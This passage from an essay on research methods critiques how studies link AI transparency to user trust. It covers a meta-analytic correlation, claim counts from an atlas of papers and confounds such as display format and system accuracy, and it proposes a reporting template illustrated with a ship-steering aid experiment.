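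The studies differed in many ways that could explain this spread. Thirty used general-purpose explanation methods such as LIME, 25 used models simple enough to interpret directly, and 20 used visual techniques. Some presented the results on interactive dashboards and others as written narratives. Atf and Lewis don't report separate correlations for these groups, so we can't tell whether any of these differences affected the correlation.

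Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, but they don't explain how the remaining interviews and observations yielded correlations with trust.

They also deliberately included two kinds of trust. "Trust enforcement" means getting people to trust a system by showing them selected information, while "trust empowerment" means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. An explanation that misled people into trusting a bad system would therefore count in favour of explainability, as would one that helped them recognise a good system. The average is thus a poor guide to whether explanations are useful, even if it accurately summarises how trust and explainability are correlated.

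### Counting claims

Another way to summarise a literature is to count the claims its papers make. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used language models to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers. Among claims that one thing affects another, the most common pair was transparency and trust, with 121 claims from 116 papers.

| Evidence behind the claim | More trust | Less trust | No effect found | Total |
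|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

In uncontrolled studies, 91% of the claims link transparency to more trust, compared with 57% in controlled experiments. One plausible reason is that many uncontrolled studies are surveys in which the same people rate a system's transparency and their trust in it. People who like a system may rate both highly. Such surveys measure perceived transparency, and they can't show that disclosing information would raise trust.

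But the counts don't establish this explanation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that the counts neither estimate a pooled effect nor explain the difference. The two groups of studies probably also differ in their systems, participants and questionnaires. There are also only 14 claims. Even if each came from a separate study, 8 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 82%.

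Transparency may have raised trust even in the six experiments with null results. Suppose it raised trust by the same amount in all 14 experiments, but each was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting the effect. We would then expect about eight positive results and six null ones, as in the table. Counting results also gives an experiment with 20 participants the same weight as one with 2,000, and ignores the size of the effect.

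The word "transparency" is ambiguous here too. A language model decided which phrases meant the same thing, and merged 54 names for chatbots built on large language models into one. That is sensible for chatbots, but the claims under "transparency" could come from several kinds of disclosure, and experiments on confidence scores, AI labels or warnings may be listed under other names. This could be why none of the 14 controlled claims reports a fall in trust, although experiments on warnings and AI disclosure have found one. Taken at face value, though, the 14 claims are mild evidence against the invented example, in which one kind of transparency raised trust and another lowered it.

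A count can still help someone find studies, because the Atlas links each claim to its source. One source it highlights, *Guided By AI* by Ha and co-workers, reports a result that an arrow from transparency to trust cannot show. Trust did not differ significantly across four transparency conditions, but people used more of the AI's suggestions in a hard task than in an easy one, even though the suggestions were less accurate in the hard task.

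### Other differences may matter more

Distinguishing kinds of transparency is useful only if the kind affects a study's results, and there are good reasons to suspect that other features of the study affect them at least as much.

Studies may get different results because they present information in different formats. Gegoff and colleagues found that a fuller display made people faster and reduced their workload, whereas earlier studies had found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. The team thinks this is probably because it used icons and graphics where others had used text.

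The task and the strength of the manipulation may matter too. Yu and Li's car-company experiment is very similar in kind to the one at the drinks company. But information about how the AI reached its decision raised trust by only 0.09 points at the car company, compared with 1.51 points at the drinks company (from 3.97 to 5.48 out of 7).

These experiments tested the same kind of transparency on similar audiences and measured the same sort of outcome. But one AI assigned people's work and the other helped with a forecast. The texts also raised perceived transparency by different amounts, about half a point at the car company and nearly four points at the drinks company. Knowing only that both studies concerned reasoning would not have been enough to predict either result.

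A system's accuracy also complicates comparisons between studies. Information that reveals a system's quality ought to raise trust if the system is good and lower it if the system is bad. The experiments Short reviews that varied accuracy and transparency together don't show a consistent pattern. Hussein and co-workers found that both raised trust and that neither changed the other's effect. In a simulated coffee factory, Kaltenbach and Dolgov found that more text about what the system was doing made trust depend more strongly on accuracy.

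Naming the kind of transparency isn't enough, as this objection points out, and authors should also report the format, the task and the system's accuracy. They still need to name the kind, because it determines which question a display answers, while the other features affect how well the display answers it. For example, a designer can show "70% confident" as an icon, a bar or a sentence, but a radiologist can't learn from any of them what happens to a patient whose tumour the program misses.

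Some evidence suggests that the kind of transparency also matters when the task stays the same. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports sensitivity and bias for students who saw an aid's confidence on every mission. With the fuller reasoning display, their sensitivity rose from 1.83 to 2.13. When the aid was more confident, their sensitivity was about the same (1.80, compared with 1.87 when it was less confident), but their bias moved from −0.23 to −0.53, meaning they were readier to accept its advice. The same students, doing the same task, therefore responded differently to the two kinds of information. This is one study with one design for each kind, so it can't show how general the difference is.

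### Too few studies in each group

The Atlas has 14 controlled claims, so at least six of the 20 combinations of transparency kind and outcome would be empty, even before dividing the studies by audience. A reviewer might reasonably prefer one rough overall answer to a separate answer for each combination with many missing.

However, dividing studies into groups can make the estimates more precise. In the invented meta-analysis, the average of all eight studies has a standard error of 0.11, while the average of each group of four has a standard error of 0.05, because the results within each group are similar. If the division had explained none of the variation, the standard error for each group would have risen to about 0.16. Reviewers can therefore check whether a division explains enough variation to make up for having fewer studies in each group.

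Reviewers should decide how to group the studies before they look at the results. Eight studies differ in dozens of ways, and a reviewer who tries grouping them by enough of these differences will eventually find one that separates high results from low ones by chance.

Reviewers can use a multilevel model instead of pooling all kinds of transparency into one group or analysing each kind separately. The model estimates an effect for each kind but moves it towards the overall average, and moves it further when there is less evidence for that kind. For example, suppose the average effect across kinds is 0.10 and the effects of different kinds have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the only study of transparency about risk finds an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, the model's estimate is 0.30, halfway between the study's result and the average. With only four kinds, reviewers can't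 estimate the standard deviation very well, so they should report how the results change under different assumptions about it.

Comparing and combining studies requires authors to record the details of each display. A reviewer can merge narrow categories later, but can't split a broad one if authors report only "high transparency". For the same reason, reviewers should classify the difference between two conditions, not the paper as a whole. If one group sees a flag and the other sees a flag, a reason and a confidence figure, the difference combines the reason and the confidence figure, so it belongs in its own category. Two people should classify the differences separately and report how often they agreed, because some displays will be hard to place.

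### A broad word for policy

Lawmakers have good reasons to keep the word "transparency" broad. People who disagree about what a bank should disclose can still agree that it should be transparent, and then negotiate the details. A narrower term might also leave out future systems. And people may have a right to some disclosures, such as being told that they are talking to a machine, regardless of how the disclosure affects their trust.

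"Transparency" can remain the title of a law or the name of a principle, but claims about its effects should specify the kind of transparency. An official who wants to know whether a rule on chatbot disclosure will raise trust shouldn't rely on the correlation of 0.196, which comes from studies of explanations. Using the same word for both makes this mistake easy to miss.

Raising trust may be the wrong aim for a policy. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and co-workers, who point out that interpretable models can also create distrust, and that these models are meant to let people judge whether trust is warranted. If a disclosure rule exposes bad systems, trust in those systems should fall, and an official who had promised that transparency would raise trust would have to call this a failure.

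### A statement for authors to fill in

Authors can make their studies much easier to combine by adding a short statement to the method and results. The statement starts with the object, audience, purpose and moment from the original specification, then adds what a reviewer needs to compare the study with others. The table shows this statement for the second experiment with the ship-steering aid Caskade in *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

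| What to report | The second Caskade experiment |
|---|---|
| Kind and object | Reliability: the aid's confidence that its advice was the best manoeuvre, as a percentage |
| Audience | 56 psychology students, taking part online |
| Purpose | To bring students' use of the advice closer to the aid's actual reliability |
| Moment | With each recommendation, when students had eight seconds to act |
| Comparison | The same recommendations without a percentage |
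| System's accuracy | Right on 24 of 32 recommendations to turn |
| Checks on what participants noticed and believed | None reported |
| Outcomes | Following right and wrong advice, distance from the other ship, trust from 1 to 10 |
| Right advice followed | 76% with percentages, 75% without |
| Wrong advice followed | 61% with, 51% without (95% interval for the difference: −8 to 26 points) |
| Trust | 7.24 with, 8.10 without (95% interval for the difference: −2.3 to 0.6) |

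The intervals are calculated from the published test results, which also imply that the comparison of trust included only 42 of the 56 students. The intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile effect in either direction. The row for checks is empty, so it is unclear whether the students ignored the percentages, misread them, or understood them and found them useless.

A reviewer counting claims would record the trust result as "transparency: no effect found". With the completed statement, the reviewer could group the result with studies of confidence displays and record that trust was 0.38 standard deviations lower with the percentages, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
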